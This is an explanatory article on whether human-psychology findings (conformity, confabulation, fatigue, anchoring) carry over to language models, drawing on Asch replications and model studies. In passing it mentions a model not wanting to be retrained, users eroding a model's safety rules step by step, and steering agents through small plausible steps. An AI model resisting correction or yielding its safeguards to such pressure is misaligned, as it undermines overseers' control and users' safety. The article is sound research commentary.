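# Analogies from human psychology in AI alignment and how they fared when tested on language models

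## What an analogy from human psychology claims about a language model

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of this work now concerns language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to act as assistants, as ChatGPT and Claude do. People often draw on human psychology to argue about how these models will behave. Psychologists have documented for decades how people conform to a majority, misreport their own motives and give way under pressure, and language models converse enough like people that these findings seem to apply to them too. Researchers have since repeated many of the psychologists' experiments on language models, which makes it possible to test whether they do.

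Five of the borrowed findings come with a conclusion about alignment:

- People change their answers to match a group (conformity), so AI agents that work together may settle on a wrong or harmful answer that each alone would have rejected.
- People give sincere-sounding but false accounts of why they acted (confabulation), so a supervisor cannot treat a model's stated reasons as a record of what produced its answer.
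- People yield to persuasion and to their own earlier small commitments, so a user may be able to talk a model out of its safety rules one step at a time.
- People judge harm by action more harshly than equal harm by inaction, and the wording of a dilemma sways them, so a model that gives moral advice may pass on the same distortions.
- People of firm character keep their values from one situation to the next, so good values, once a model has them, should hold in situations that its training never covered.

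### The form of the argument

All five are arguments from analogy. In such an argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) lays out, one starts from a source that resembles a target in some known respects, notes a further feature of the source, and concludes that the target has that feature too, or something like it. Here people are the source and the language model is the target. With the steps spelled out, the argument runs:

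1. People show effect X in condition C.
2. They do so because of cause M.
3. The model resembles people in respect R.
4. So the model will show X in C.

Suppose an employee praises the boss's bad plan for fear of losing their job. Someone notices that a chatbot writes polite, fluent English, as employees do, and concludes that it will praise a user's bad plans. The conclusion may well be true, but the argument doesn't support it, because a chatbot has no job to lose and writing polite English has no bearing on fear of dismissal.

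In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse introduced terms that help describe this fault. She laid out an analogy as a table with a column for each of the two things compared. Horizontal relations are similarities between the columns, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations connect the features within a column, mainly as cause and effect. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but the argument mostly lacks vertical relations, because Reid gave little account of how a moon or rotation on an axis helps to produce life.

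Piling up similarities does not repair this. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules that "is congruent with" obeys among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, yet nobody expects congruent line segments to flock. Hesse therefore required a causal connection in the source, no compelling reason to deny a connection of the same kind in the target, and no known difference in anything essential. (She also asked for observable similarities, which would rule out every analogy in mathematics.)

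Her causal condition is probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of his laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and a sulphurous smell, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. He knew that the twelve properties went together with the thirteenth in the fluid, but he knew of no cause that connected them. Paul Bartha's looser account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, allows Franklin's inference. It requires a clear connection in the source, causal or otherwise, between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over, and no critical difference that would block the same connection in the target. For an argument from psychology, R therefore has to include whatever M needs to operate. If people flatter because approval benefits them,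 the argument has to show that the model's training rewarded approval, and the model's politeness is irrelevant.

Most analogies between people and models are best used to find hypotheses worth testing. Benjamin Franklin used one this way when he ended his list of similarities between lightning and electricity with the words "Let the experiment be made." Without a test, an analogy can misdirect research for years. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms were like tuning forks and searched spectral lines for the frequency patterns of sound, until quantum theory explained the lines differently.

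### How a language model is made

Whether a resemblance bears on the cause depends on where a model's behaviour comes from, which means its training.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Text enters as numbers, each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it, and the last layer yields a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The multipliers are called weights, and training adjusts them. The intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular text are called activations. Researchers can read activations and also change them mid-computation to test what effects they have. Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, for example, describes activation patterns that control a network's character traits.

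In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the network a huge body of text, mostly written by people, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors in predicting that text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) shows a base model completing a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. In the finished story, David weighs friendship against ambition and writes a lukewarm reference. Text like this is hard to predict without some representation of what people want and believe.

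Post-training is the further training that turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its weights so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. In preference training, human or AI judges pick the answers they prefer, and the training rewards similar answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Another method uses a program to check answers, for instance in mathematics or code, and rewards the correct ones. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before or with the answer. The chain of thought is output text, distinct from the activations that produced it.

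To generate a reply, a program draws the next word at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. One early draw can change the rest of the reply. Asking the same question a hundred times may therefore produce seventy answers of one kind and thirty of another, and experimenters report the rate because a single reply could mislead them. The rate describes one model, not a group like the hundred volunteers in a human study, so it reveals little about how a different model would answer.

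### Which resemblances bear on the cause

Fluent language is the weakest candidate for R. *LLMorphism* (2026) accepts that models produce language resembling ours but questions whether this is evidence that they think like us. People naturally make this inference because speech is one of the main ways they express their thoughts to each other.

The source of the training text is a better basis for the analogy. Marks and colleagues argue that a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real and fictional people, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, one can reason about the Assistant as one would about a character in a novel. If the character prefers not to answer harmful requests, one can predict that it will also not want to be retrained to comply. They also discuss errors that look unlike anything human, such as a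 model with advanced mathematical skills claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and attribute them to the limits of the network that simulates the character.

This kind of resemblance supports a prediction of X but gives much weaker support for M. A network that has learned how frightened people write could produce frightened replies without anything inside it that works like fear. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models' decision biases come from such imitation, which persists even where the text labels the behaviour as a bias. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) attributes some of the differences between models and people to training that aims to generate text rather than copy human thought. The training text also includes accounts of the famous experiments, so a model may just be reproducing a published result.

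### Four levels of match

An analogy can thus be right about what a language model does and wrong about why. Psychiatry has faced the same difficulty with animal models. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022) recounts Willner's three criteria for animal models of depression: whether the symptoms look alike, whether the underlying process is the same, and whether the model identifies the drugs that work. In Seligman's experiments on learned helplessness, dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks later sat passively through shocks they could have escaped. Various antidepressants reversed this passivity, while drugs that do not help depressed people left it unchanged. Helplessness is therefore useful for testing drugs, but it is a less exact model of depression because it also occurs with other psychiatric disorders. *Criteria of validity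 for animal models of psychiatric disorders* (Belzung and Lemoine, 2011) divides the criteria further, separating what triggers the disorder, its mechanism and what brings remission.

An analogy from human psychology can apply to a language model at four levels: the behaviour, its moderators (conditions that strengthen or weaken it, such as group size or task difficulty), its cause, and the remedy.

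| Level | Held | Held in part | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model shows X in C, clearly more often than in a control condition | Only some models show it, or only in some versions of C | No effect, or the opposite one |
| Moderators | What strengthens or weakens X in people does the same in the model | Some moderators carry over | They make no difference or work in reverse |
| Cause | Changing M, or a working counterpart of it in the model, changes X as it does in people | M accounts for a share of the effect | Something else accounts for it |
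| Remedy | What reduces X in people reduces it in the model | It helps less, or only in some models | It does nothing or makes matters worse |

Where nobody has run the test, the level stays open.

A language model can match people at one level and not at another. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models told to act like humans reproduced people's biases accurately, but in most cases failed to reproduce how mental load alters those biases. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) proposes that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism, but that diverging behaviour does imply distinct ones. The second inference needs some care. *Encore*, a review of animal models of stress and depression, points out that similar causes need not produce similar symptoms, and a model may fail to show an effect merely because it cannot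 do the task.

The number of levels an analogy has to pass depends on its use. To forecast what a model will do, the analogy only has to hold for behaviour and moderators. For example, if a model agrees with a majority more as the majority grows, a developer can plan for that without knowing why. A remedy acts on a cause, so a developer must either know the cause or test the remedy on the model. Testing it without knowing the cause is legitimate. Some rodent tests for depression involve behaviours that people never show, and according to *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, researchers accept them mainly because antidepressants reverse the behaviours. The drawback is that developers can't learn whether a remedy carries over to the model until they have tested it.

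### A worked example: tiredness

Take an invented analogy: people err when they are tired, so models err late in long tasks.

Failing late in a long task does not establish something like tiredness, because a mistake becomes more likely as the task gets longer even if the error rate per step is constant. If the chance of getting a step right is always p, the chance of t steps without a mistake is pᵗ, and the longest task that succeeds with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run drops to one half after about 69 steps. For something like tiredness, the error rate per step has to rise. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that it does. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest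 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs, and accuracy on individual turns kept falling.

Results on other tasks are more mixed. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found no gradual loss of facts or instructions over hundreds of turns, though recalling a fact is easier than reasoning with it. In the web-design conversations of *FronTalk* (2026), the performance of Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 fell sharply as the text grew longer, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro still did fairly well.

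The factors that moderate human fatigue, such as hours awake and breaks, don't apply to a model, which works from the text it is given regardless of how much time has passed. The content of that text did matter. When Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that all the model's earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was much higher, and it fell as they added more errors. Correcting a tired person's earlier mistakes would not restore their accuracy. People also tend to get better at a repeated task with practice.

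Those experiments point to two causes, neither of them fatigue. One is the length of the context. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even when the history contained no errors, although this drop was mostly absent in models with more than 200 billion parameters (weights). *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports the same effect in two small models, which failed long problems even after retrieving all the relevant evidence. The other cause is the model's own earlier mistakes, which affected larger models too. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and when the text is full of errors, that is another error.

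Performance can also fall for reasons specific to the task. *ProgramDistill* (2026) found that software tasks with more interdependent repairs were harder even when the texts were of similar length. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) measured an average performance drop of 39% across 15 models when users revealed their requirements bit by bit. The models guessed at a solution early and then relied on the guess. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes such drops to a communication breakdown between user and model rather than to any loss of ability in the model.

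The remedies follow these causes. Sinha and colleagues deleted all but the most recent turns, and performance improved as they kept fewer. This was possible because each new total in their task depends only on the last one. A shorter context also helped Claude Sonnet 4 in *FronTalk*, though it still scored well below what it achieved when it received everything at once. Qwen3 models trained in step-by-step reasoning were unaffected by past errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Instructions to recheck earlier work, which might well help a tired person, gave mixed results. Some models improved at first and then ran out of room for text, and others made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Liu and colleagues reduced the decline caused by piecemeal requirements by having a second component rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu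 and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to recover 92–100% of their single-turn performance on such tasks.

Rest does nothing for a language model. A fresh conversation may help, and someone who believed the model was tired might happen to start one the next morning. But they could just as easily reopen the old conversation, with every mistake still in it.

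## Yielding to a majority in Asch's experiment and in models

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would contradict what they saw to agree with a group. He described the experiment in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom, looked at a line on a card and said aloud which of three other lines had the same length. Only one was a real participant. The rest were confederates working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The participant nearly always sat second to last, so he heard almost everyone else's answer before giving his own.

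The right answer was easy to see. The confederates' choices were off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. According to Asch's fuller account, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), 35 of the 37 people who judged the same lines without a group made no mistakes, and their overall error rate was below 1%. The error rate was 36.8% among the 123 participants who faced a unanimous majority.

Participants varied widely around that average. About a quarter never yielded, and slightly more than a quarter yielded on eight or more of the 12 trials. Asch emphasised that most answers were correct. Later retellings tend to play this down, according to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present their field.

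Asch then varied the group. Participants erred on 3.6% of trials with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. After that the rate levelled off, at 35.1% with four opponents and 31.2% with fifteen. A single ally who answered correctly cut errors to a quarter of their usual rate. A dissenter who chose a worse line than the majority still brought errors down to 9%. Asch looked for a mistake so glaring that nobody would go along with it, but never found one. Some participants yielded even when the lines differed by seven inches.

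Later researchers have obtained similar results. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with about 200 students in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. They also cite an analysis of 44 close replications, in which the error rate averaged 25%. The group also influenced opinions. On questions such as whether trade unions should have more power, the share of participants who said yes differed by an average of 38 percentage points depending on what the confederates had said.

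### Informational and normative influence

Asch's participants gave different reasons for yielding. Some quickly decided that they were wrong and the majority was right. Some did not want to spoil his results, and some took their disagreement as a sign of a personal defect they had to hide.

Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* distinguished two kinds of influence that could explain such reasons. Informational influence is following others because one takes their answers as evidence about reality, while normative influence is following others to meet their expectations, whatever one believes. Informational influence doesn't require other people. For example, someone who misjudges which of two lines is longer may change their mind when a trusted measuring instrument disagrees.

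Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's experiment under several conditions, with 24 trials per participant on which the others were unanimously wrong. Participants who sat face to face with the confederates gave the majority's answer 7.1 times on average. The average was 5.9 among those who sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. People make far fewer errors alone, and Deutsch and Gerard attribute the errors that persisted under anonymity to informational influence, although some participants had not realised that their answers were anonymous.

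Other participants sat behind the same partitions but were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Errors more than doubled, to 12.5, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of these 15 participants mentioned feeling obligated to the others, which nobody did in the anonymous condition without a prize. Uncertainty had a smaller effect, with participants yielding somewhat more often when the experimenter removed the lines before anyone answered.

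Informational influence carries over easily to language models. In human writing, an answer that several people agree on is probably right more often than one they reject, so a model trained to predict such writing could be expected to follow the majority. Normative influence would require something in the model that works like a wish for acceptance. A simpler possibility is that the model continues a pattern without either kind of influence, because a text in which six speakers in a row have said "B" is likely to continue with "B".

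### Group size, dissent and difficulty

In versions of Asch's experiment for language models, researchers give the model a text that poses a question and lists the answers other participants supposedly gave, then ask for its own answer. This differs from situations where a single user objects to the model's answer, or where the model might copy a teammate's cheating.

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on factual, common-sense and counting questions that the model had answered correctly when alone. As the number of unanimous wrong participants grew from one to nine, the models gave the wrong answer more often. When the participants gave scattered wrong answers instead, adding more participants made little difference to Llama 3 8B, so the drop in accuracy came from the agreement and not from the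 longer dialogue.

Like people, the models conformed more when questions were harder. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 8B conformed more in the subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78. The models also yielded more on questions where their initial confidence was low. They responded less like people to the other speakers' confidence. Answers that sounded certain increased conformity in all four models. Hesitant answers, such as "I guess it's this one", reduced it in two models but increased it in the other two, which is odd if the models were weighing evidence.

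Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, came closer to Asch's experiment by using pictures. They showed 12 open models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, a reference line between two other lines and asked which of the two matched it. Two similar tasks used coloured squares and boxes of dots. The model had to reply with only A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability of each letter. They defined conformity with N confederates as the probability of the wrong letter, p_wrong(N). They used only images for which the model, when alone, gave the right letter with probability 1.

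All 12 models yielded to the majority, but most did so in a different pattern from Asch's human subjects. Human errors stop rising at three or four confederates, when about two thirds of answers are still correct. In most of the models, the probability of a wrong answer (p_wrong) kept rising as the group grew. In some it came close to 1, even though these models were always right when alone. Only a few of the larger models levelled off at three or four confederates. Bellina and colleagues are inconsistent about the effect of model size. They report in their abstract that larger models conform less on simple tasks, but in their discussion that small and large models conform to a comparable degree.

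Breaking the group's unanimity had an effect closer to what Asch found. When 20% of the listed answers were correct, Qwen2.5 32B conformed much less, and when half were correct it hardly conformed. Bellina and colleagues see this as an internal response to social disagreement, but a model that just followed the most frequent answer would behave the same way. With only two letters available, every dissenting answer is also a vote for the right one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of dissent from that of a smaller majority.

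Conformity also rose with the difficulty of the images, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for Qwen2.5 32B on the colour task. The model's confidence had no consistent effect on conformity, contrary to what Zhu and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Bellina and colleagues had excluded every image on which the model was unsure.

Other conditions in the experiment came from Social Impact Theory, which the psychologist Bibb Latané set out in 1981. On this theory, the influence of a group depends on the number of people in it, their strength (authority or expertise, for example) and their immediacy, meaning how close they are in space, time or social terms. The models broadly followed it:

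- **Strength.** The models conformed more when the confederates were scientists, judges or policemen, and less when they were children or chatbots. Strong sources raised conformity by about 15% on average over the neutral "participants".
- **Social closeness.** Sharing a nationality or ethnicity with the confederates increased conformity, and so did a meaningless group label such as a letter. In some models the difference between same-group and other-group confederates reached about 60%.
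- **Distance in space and time.** Conformity fell by up to about 30% when the replies supposedly came from several metres away or several minutes earlier.

The last of these shows that a moderator can have the same effect on people and models for different reasons. Someone standing near a human participant can watch the participant's reaction and respond to it. A model receives every reply as text in the same prompt, and people described as ten metres away are no worse at judging colours. The words themselves must have changed the model's answer, probably through what it learned in training about how people react to those around them.

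### Obvious answers and plausible ones

Asch's result was surprising because many participants yielded to the majority even though the correct answer was obvious. Deferring to several other people on a hard question is often sensible, so conformity in models is also best tested on questions where the majority is plainly wrong.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, varied how acceptable the group's answer was to the model. They tested six of the most advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. As an easy task, they chose ten sentences with a missing word, because filling gaps is close to what models learn in pretraining. Each model filled each gap 100 times. In the sentence about the "____ destruction of the rainforest", GPT-6 Luna most often chose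 "relentless".

The researchers then collected two kinds of alternative to the model's favourite word. Some were words the model had written in at least five of the 100 attempts. The others were words it had never written, which a separate model generated at near, medium and far distances in meaning from the favourite.

Next came multiple-choice questions with two of these words and two fillers. The model answered each question 100 times alone. It then answered 100 times after reading that n other participants had all chosen the same word, namely whichever of the two the model had picked less often alone. The conformity shift Δₙ measures how much more often it then chose that word:

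Δₙ = kₙ/Nₙ − k₀/N₀

N₀ is the number of valid answers the model gave alone, and k₀ is the number of those that matched the group's word. Nₙ and kₙ are the same counts for answers given with n others. If a model chose the group's word in 10 of 100 valid answers alone and in 59 of 100 with the group, the shift would be 49 percentage points.

The average shifts with ten others, for questions that included the model's favourite word, were:

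| Alternative to the favourite word | Average shift with ten others |
|---|---|
| Another word the model itself used | 49 points |
| Unused word, near in meaning | 30 points |
| Unused word, medium distance | 24 points |
| Unused word, far in meaning | 0 points |

None of the six models moved by more than 2 points on any type of question that included a far word. They all conformed on the other questions, to different degrees. When the choice was between words that the model already used, the shift with ten others ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. The effect of group size resembled the human one more than it did in most of Bellina and colleagues' models. On average, the shift grew as the number of others rose to five, then changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. The researchers tested no group of three or four, so the shift may have levelled off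 at the same group size as in Asch's experiment.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call shifts between a model's own words informational and shifts towards unused words normative, without claiming that models experience social pressure. The normative label fits poorly. If a word has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt, the chance that it never appears in 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A near word may therefore be one that the model treats as acceptable but rarely writes. Normative influence can lead people to give answers that they do not find plausible at all, but the models did not shift towards the far words. This is more striking because the far words were not false; they fitted the gap and only changed the sentence's meaning.

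Other results are consistent with this. Zhu and colleagues had checked only that the model answered correctly once, which does not show that the answer was obvious, and the model conformed more often when its confidence was low. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports conformity indistinguishable from zero on a perceptual question when the prompt did not name the experiment.

Bellina and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly complete yielding on images that the models had judged perfectly when alone. Several differences in design could explain the conflict with the results from frontier models:

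- **The models.** Bellina and colleagues used open models of at most 34 billion parameters, while Rajasekaran and Vasileiou used much more capable ones.
- **Room to think.** Bellina and colleagues allowed one letter and nothing else. The frontier models ran at their default settings, which may have let some of them reason before answering.
- **Pictures against words.** The evidence for the right answer was in an image and the majority's answers were in text. A model that relies more on text than on images would side with the majority for reasons unrelated to pressure.
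- **Letters against meanings.** "B" is an equally natural reply whatever the picture shows, so nothing about the letter itself discourages copying it. A far word clashes with the model's own idea of the sentence.

One way to narrow this down would be to test the frontier models on Bellina and colleagues' images, both with and without letting them reason before answering. On current evidence, the analogy holds only partly for behaviour. Many kinds of models switch from one acceptable answer to another to match a majority, but the clearest evidence that models yield when the right answer is obvious comes from smaller ones that had to answer with a single letter.

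Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could more easily mislead a frontier model in a group of AI agents by leading it through a series of small, plausible steps, each supported by a few agents, than by confronting it with a large majority for an answer far from its own. They did not test such a series.

### Being seen and being judged

If normative influence is at work, a model should conform more when others can see its answer. Bellina and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt, in 100 different wordings, to tell the model that the other participants either would or would not see its reply. Most models conformed more in public. The difference was largest in Gemma 3 27B, at nearly 20%, while Qwen2.5 32B showed no significant difference.

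In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) used a task with no correct answer. They told six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 70B, that a group of 20 was voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They assigned the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several other members favoured the other fruit. They counted how often the model voted with those members in 120 runs. Since neither fruit is correct, they regarded any increase in conformity caused by social conditions as normative.

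When four others agreed, a named ballot produced more conformity than a secret one in four of the six models. Adding the sentence "This vote will be used in your performance review" to the prompt increased conformity in five models, including GPT-5.1, which the named ballot alone had barely affected. The prospect of working with the same people again increased conformity in four models. Llama 3.1 70B's conformity could not rise further because it already voted with the others every time under the named ballot. None of these conditions affected Llama 3.1 8B.

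Bito and colleagues also added a history of earlier meetings in which the group had supported one speaker's proposals. Four models became more likely to follow that speaker, and in three, some of this influence passed to a stranger who wore a shirt of the same colour.

Publicity, evaluation and a continuing relationship all strengthen normative influence in people, so many of the factors that moderate conformity in people carry over to models. Whether they work through a social motive in models is less clear, because the model had no view of its own about fruit. The prompt gave it both a preference and a reason to vote differently, in one sentence each.

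The sentence about the performance review leaves the model to infer which vote would please the reviewers, so it is not quite an instruction to conform. But reviewers would have little to reward in a choice between a banana and an apple except agreement, and the prompt probably wouldn't mention a review that had no bearing on the vote. A model trained on many stories about offices could also predict that an employee would go along with the team, and vote accordingly, without caring about anyone's approval. Whatever the reason, agents whose prompts mention reviews or lasting teams may agree with each other too readily.

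Finding evidence of a motive would require changing the model's internals or training without changing the prompt. Bito and colleagues took a first step by examining activations in Llama 3.1 70B. They subtracted the activations under the secret ballot from those under the named ballot to get a direction of change for normative influence. For informational influence, they compared prompts in which the other participants had inspected the room's wall colour and lighting with prompts in which those participants had not. They then measured the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

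The similarity was below zero up to about the 25th layer and rose rapidly only in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output. Bito and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of influence may be represented differently in the early layers, and they describe the analysis as ongoing. But the prompts also differ in content. A sentence about ballots and one about wall colours would change the activations differently even in a model that ignored both when it voted. A cleaner comparison would use a single prompt and contrast the runs in which the model conformed with the runs in which it didn't.

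### Repetition, and what reduces conformity

Zhu and colleagues compared models that had only been pretrained with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The pretrained-only versions conformed more, so conformity in these models did not originate in preference training or any other post-training.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the list of identical answers with a single line in which an organiser said that everyone so far had chosen B. They did this because the models paid too much attention to the repeated answer. Conformity fell, although the line contains the same information about the majority. This suggests that repetition in the text accounts for part of the effect, though a person might also feel less pressure from a summary than from six people speaking in turn. It is still unclear how much of the rest is informational and whether any of it is normative.

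A dissenter greatly reduces conformity in people, and also reduces it in models. Zhu and colleagues, like Asch, added one participant who gave a wrong answer different from the majority's, and conformity fell, especially in the two models that had conformed most. They note that dissent helps people less with opinions than with facts, but it helped the models equally with both.

Deutsch and Gerard found another remedy, which none of these four model studies tried. When participants behind the partitions first wrote their own answer on a sheet of paper, their errors fell from 5.9 to 1.4. Even writing on an erasable pad, which they wiped clean after each trial, reduced errors to 3.9. Developers could try the same with AI agents by having each one record its answer before it reads the others'. But a model also tends to build on its own earlier text, so a mistaken first answer might become harder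 to correct.

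## Whether a model shows an effect or recognises the experiment

A language model that agrees with a wrong majority may have a general tendency to conform. But its training text describes Asch's experiment, so it may also be repeating a result it learned, or playing the part of a participant because it recognised the experiment from the prompt. Only a general tendency would carry over to tasks that don't resemble an experiment.

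Psychologists have a similar problem with people, who may guess what a study is about and act accordingly. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The psychologist Martin Orne reported in 1959 that an effect appeared only among subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a much larger 2019 test in which telling more than 12,000 participants the hypothesis did not change the results.

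### How often models recognise an experiment

The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 studies that used language models to simulate social behaviour. The researchers gave the studies' prompts to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what each simulation was about. The models identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases overall, and in about 84% of those concerning conformity. In a pilot with older models and fewer studies, the rate was 50.8%.

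Recognising an experiment doesn't have to change how a model behaves in it. Two groups of researchers argued about this in 2025. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had repeatedly paired up models and rewarded each pair for choosing the same word. Whole populations settled on one word, although each model dealt with only one partner at a time. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the rules to 14 models. Most recognised a coordination game and knew that the best move after a success is to repeat it, so the models in the earlier experiment might have been acting out what they had read about such games.

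In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that this knowledge would have led to a different outcome. If every model had stuck with its first successful word, different pairs would have settled on different words and the population would never have agreed on one. Small committed minorities also overturned established words, which shouldn't happen if models just repeat whatever has worked. But Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that recall may spoil other experiments. In their informal tests of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects, most models said they had based their choices on the published literature.

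### Naming the experiment and changing its content

Joy Bose's *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* covers seven classic experiments and 41,904 trials. Bose varied the prompts because asking a model whether it recognises an experiment can't show whether recognition explains its behaviour. Half the prompts named the experiment, for instance by telling the model it was a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. The rest presented the same task as routine work. Bose also ran each task with its textbook content and with invented content of the same structure, such as strings of made-up symbols in place of lines.

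Some prompts also opened with a one-sentence persona, either agreeable (warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony) or disagreeable (sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others).

An effect is unlikely to occur in ordinary tasks if it appears only when the prompt names the experiment, and it was probably recall if it disappears with invented content. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, without a persona.

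| Effect and measure | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: answers matching the wrong majority | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Framing: difference in choices between two wordings | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points | about 50 points |
| Anchoring: index from 0 (none) to 1 (full) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
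| Sunk cost: extra willingness to continue | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | about 35 points |

In the conformity task, five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer before the model replied. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B went from never conforming to conforming at more than twice the human rate. In some of these replies it gave the correct length and then wrote that it was following the group, so it had not misjudged the lines. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, conformed less than 1% of the time whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

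The 70-billion-parameter Llama conformed on 46.2% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and added the agreeable persona. With invented symbols in place of Asch's lines, this fell to 3.8%, which Bose takes as a sign of recall. The Llama models also made more mistakes on the symbols when answering alone, which makes the comparison less clear, but a harder task would normally increase conformity. For gpt-oss-120B, the same change only reduced conformity from 96.7% to 85.8%, so it was not just recalling Asch's lines.

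Framing followed a similar pattern. People tend to prefer a sure outcome to a gamble when a problem describes the outcomes as gains, and the gamble when it describes the same outcomes as losses. Without the name, gpt-oss-120B nearly always took the sure option under both wordings. With the name, it took the sure option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses. The effect was even larger with invented scenarios, which rules out recall of the published figures. The model may still have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and produced that result. Under the disagreeable persona, the effect reversed and the model gambled more when the problem described the outcomes as gains.

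The name of either effect may work as an instruction. A model told that it is a participant in a conformity experiment could reasonably take this as a request to behave like one. Bose proposes separating the two possibilities with a false label, such as calling the conformity task a study of anchoring, but has not yet run this test.

### Anchoring, and when it makes sense

Anchoring is the pull of a number that one has just considered on one's own estimate. Suppose some people first consider whether a river is longer than 200 km and then estimate its length at 400 km on average. Others first consider 1,000 km and estimate 800 km. The anchoring index is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors:

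(800 − 400) / (1,000 − 200) = 0.5

For gpt-oss-120B, the index depended on the content of the question and hardly at all on the label. On general-knowledge questions, the median index was zero under every persona, named or unnamed. On invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, which means the model roughly repeated the anchor.

That may be a sensible answer. Someone who has a guess m of their own and sees a possibly informative number a could combine them as

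estimate = (1 − w)m + wa, where w = σₘ² / (σₘ² + σₐ²)

Here σₘ² is the uncertainty (variance) of the guess and σₐ² is that of the anchor. If the guess does not depend on the anchor, the anchoring index equals w. Someone who knows the answer has σₘ² = 0 and ignores the anchor. For the price of a commodity that does not exist, σₘ² is very large and w approaches 1, because the anchor is the only information available. Bose's results fit both extremes, but Bose did not test the questions in between, where people have some knowledge but not enough and show anchoring.

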